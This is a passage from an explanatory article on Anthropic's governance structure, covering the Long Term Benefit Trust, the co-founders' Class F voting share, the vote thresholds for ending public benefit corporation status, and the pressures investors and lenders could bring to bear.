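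Whether employees would do so is uncertain. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the nonprofit's directors in 2023. Employees often trust the executives they work for, and many own stock that an exit might make more valuable. Anthropic also decides whom to hire and dismiss, so it can change who is in this group. An employee vote is therefore a better check on the co-founders when the staff disagree with them.

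Other people have limited means of enforcing the Trust's duties. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough, according to an account of the Trust by Morley and colleagues that AI Lab Watch quotes. AI Lab Watch's author at first worried that investors could use this right to control the trustees, but later added in the comments on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* that an independent person had described the term as normal in Delaware law and relevant only if the Trust broke the rules. The author had not verified this.

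Even on that more reassuring reading, enforcement is up to the company and its investors, who might welcome an exit. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent that a state attorney general could sue for approving an exit. Since the listing, a stockholder with $2 million of stock has been able to bring a balancing suit, but would probably struggle to win.

### When the co-founders disagree or leave

Seven co-founders initially own the company that holds the Class F share, and a majority of those who remain must agree on how to vote it. Four of them can therefore cast 50.1% of the votes. If only three remained, two would be enough.

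If no majority agrees, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock. Suppose the co-founders are divided over an exit and holders cast 80% of the Class A votes. If the Founder LLC splits its votes to match those cast, the exit would pass with just under 56% of the Class A votes cast. Without the Class F share, it would need 62.5% at the same turnout. A deadlock among the co-founders therefore lets public investors decide the outcome. It also makes it easier for them to reach a majority of the outstanding votes, because the Founder LLC casts all of its votes even when many other holders don't vote.

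The Class F share disappears once the number of the seven founders still in the Founder LLC has been below three for 90 days. The Class A holders would then have the whole general vote. The Trust's share has no end date, so its directors would still control whether a proposal to end PBC status reached the stockholders. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone.

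| Situation | Needed to approve an exit by default | Needed under the old two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the remaining co-founders favors it | The Founder LLC's vote alone | The Founder LLC and about a third of all Class A votes |
| The co-founders are deadlocked | 55.5% of the Class A votes cast | 74.1% of the Class A votes cast |
| The Class F share no longer exists | 62.5% of the Class A votes cast | 83.3% of the Class A votes cast |

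Every row assumes that the board has proposed the exit and that no charter lock applies. The second and third rows also assume that holders cast 80% of the Class A votes.

Delaware's repeal of the two-thirds rule could therefore matter most after the co-founders are gone. While they control the Class F share, they can block any exit from PBC status under either rule. After that, investors who want to preserve the public benefit and hold 35% of the votes could have blocked an exit on their own under the old rule. They would now need other stockholders to vote against it or not vote, unless the Trust's directors had already refused to propose it.

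The number of possible voters could also grow. Class N stock generally converts to Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so shares that Amazon or Google cannot vote today may carry votes once someone else owns them. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stock, but a gift does not always transfer the votes. Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Those votes could still count after the Class F share is gone.

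### Arguments for and against the structure

Anthropic justifies the Trust by arguing that commercial pressure could push even a PBC toward careless decisions. In *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, the company treats PBC status as a baseline that lets directors balance profit against the public benefit. It says the Trust can go further by ensuring leaders have reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks and protect them from theft by governments, rather than prioritize being first to market.

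The argument for giving the co-founders control as well is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a passage of the filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Their majority also prevents an outside buyer from purchasing enough stock to take over the general vote, which is valuable protection for a PBC against investors who want to drop the public benefit.

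The co-founders also have some reasons to keep PBC status. Without it, the board would have less freedom to put safety ahead of profit, and public stockholders would have stronger grounds to sue over decisions that reduced their returns. Founders who already control the vote may see little benefit in making it easier for investors to sue.

The Class F share protects the mission from investors, but this protection depends on what the co-founders want. Under the 2015 rule, public investors could have helped stop an exit that the co-founders favored. Now only the board and any special charter terms could stop one, so the Trust has to protect the mission from the co-founders.

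The trustees are more independent of the people they oversee than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Lichtenberg reported that the four serving in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty.

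None of the four is mainly known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust still looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This criticism matters more for technical decisions than for an exit. Trustees can recognize that deleting the public benefit would weaken Anthropic's obligations without knowing how to test a model. But they might need that expertise to judge a claim that the company could develop AI more safely with money from an investor who demanded the deletion.

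Fried and Reiter write from the investors' side about boards and trusts that can override the people who provide a company's capital. Their paper's title refers to Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. Two decades later, the board and Unilever were fighting over sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and Unilever could not simply tell the board what that mission required, even though it owned the business.

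Anthropic's investors face a related risk that directors chosen by the Trust could delay a profitable model and Class A holders could not vote them out. The structure is meant to allow this if the model is dangerous, but investors would bear much of the loss if the directors were wrong. This risk also gives investors a reason to want Anthropic to end its PBC status, although they cannot force it to do so while the co-founders hold the Class F share.

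Founder control has not generally meant poor returns. Technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, because founders of unusually promising companies are better able to demand them. The data also do not show whether founders keep a public commitment when it reduces profits.

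That question has no close precedent. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026) is a podcast interview with the law professor Roberto Tallarita about Anthropic's filing as an "experiment in corporate governance". In the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Other experts told the news agency that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

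This leeway reduces the need for a formal exit, as it does at other PBCs with broad purposes. An exit would become more attractive if a funder insisted on it or if directors wanted to sell the company to the highest bidder.

Anthropic is under little immediate pressure of this kind. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private share sale. But Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Large suppliers and lenders could therefore gain influence over Anthropic without votes. Rijo reported that Google can already tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A future lender could similarly negotiate over PBC status, and the co-founders could supply the stockholder vote if they and the Trust's directors accepted the terms.
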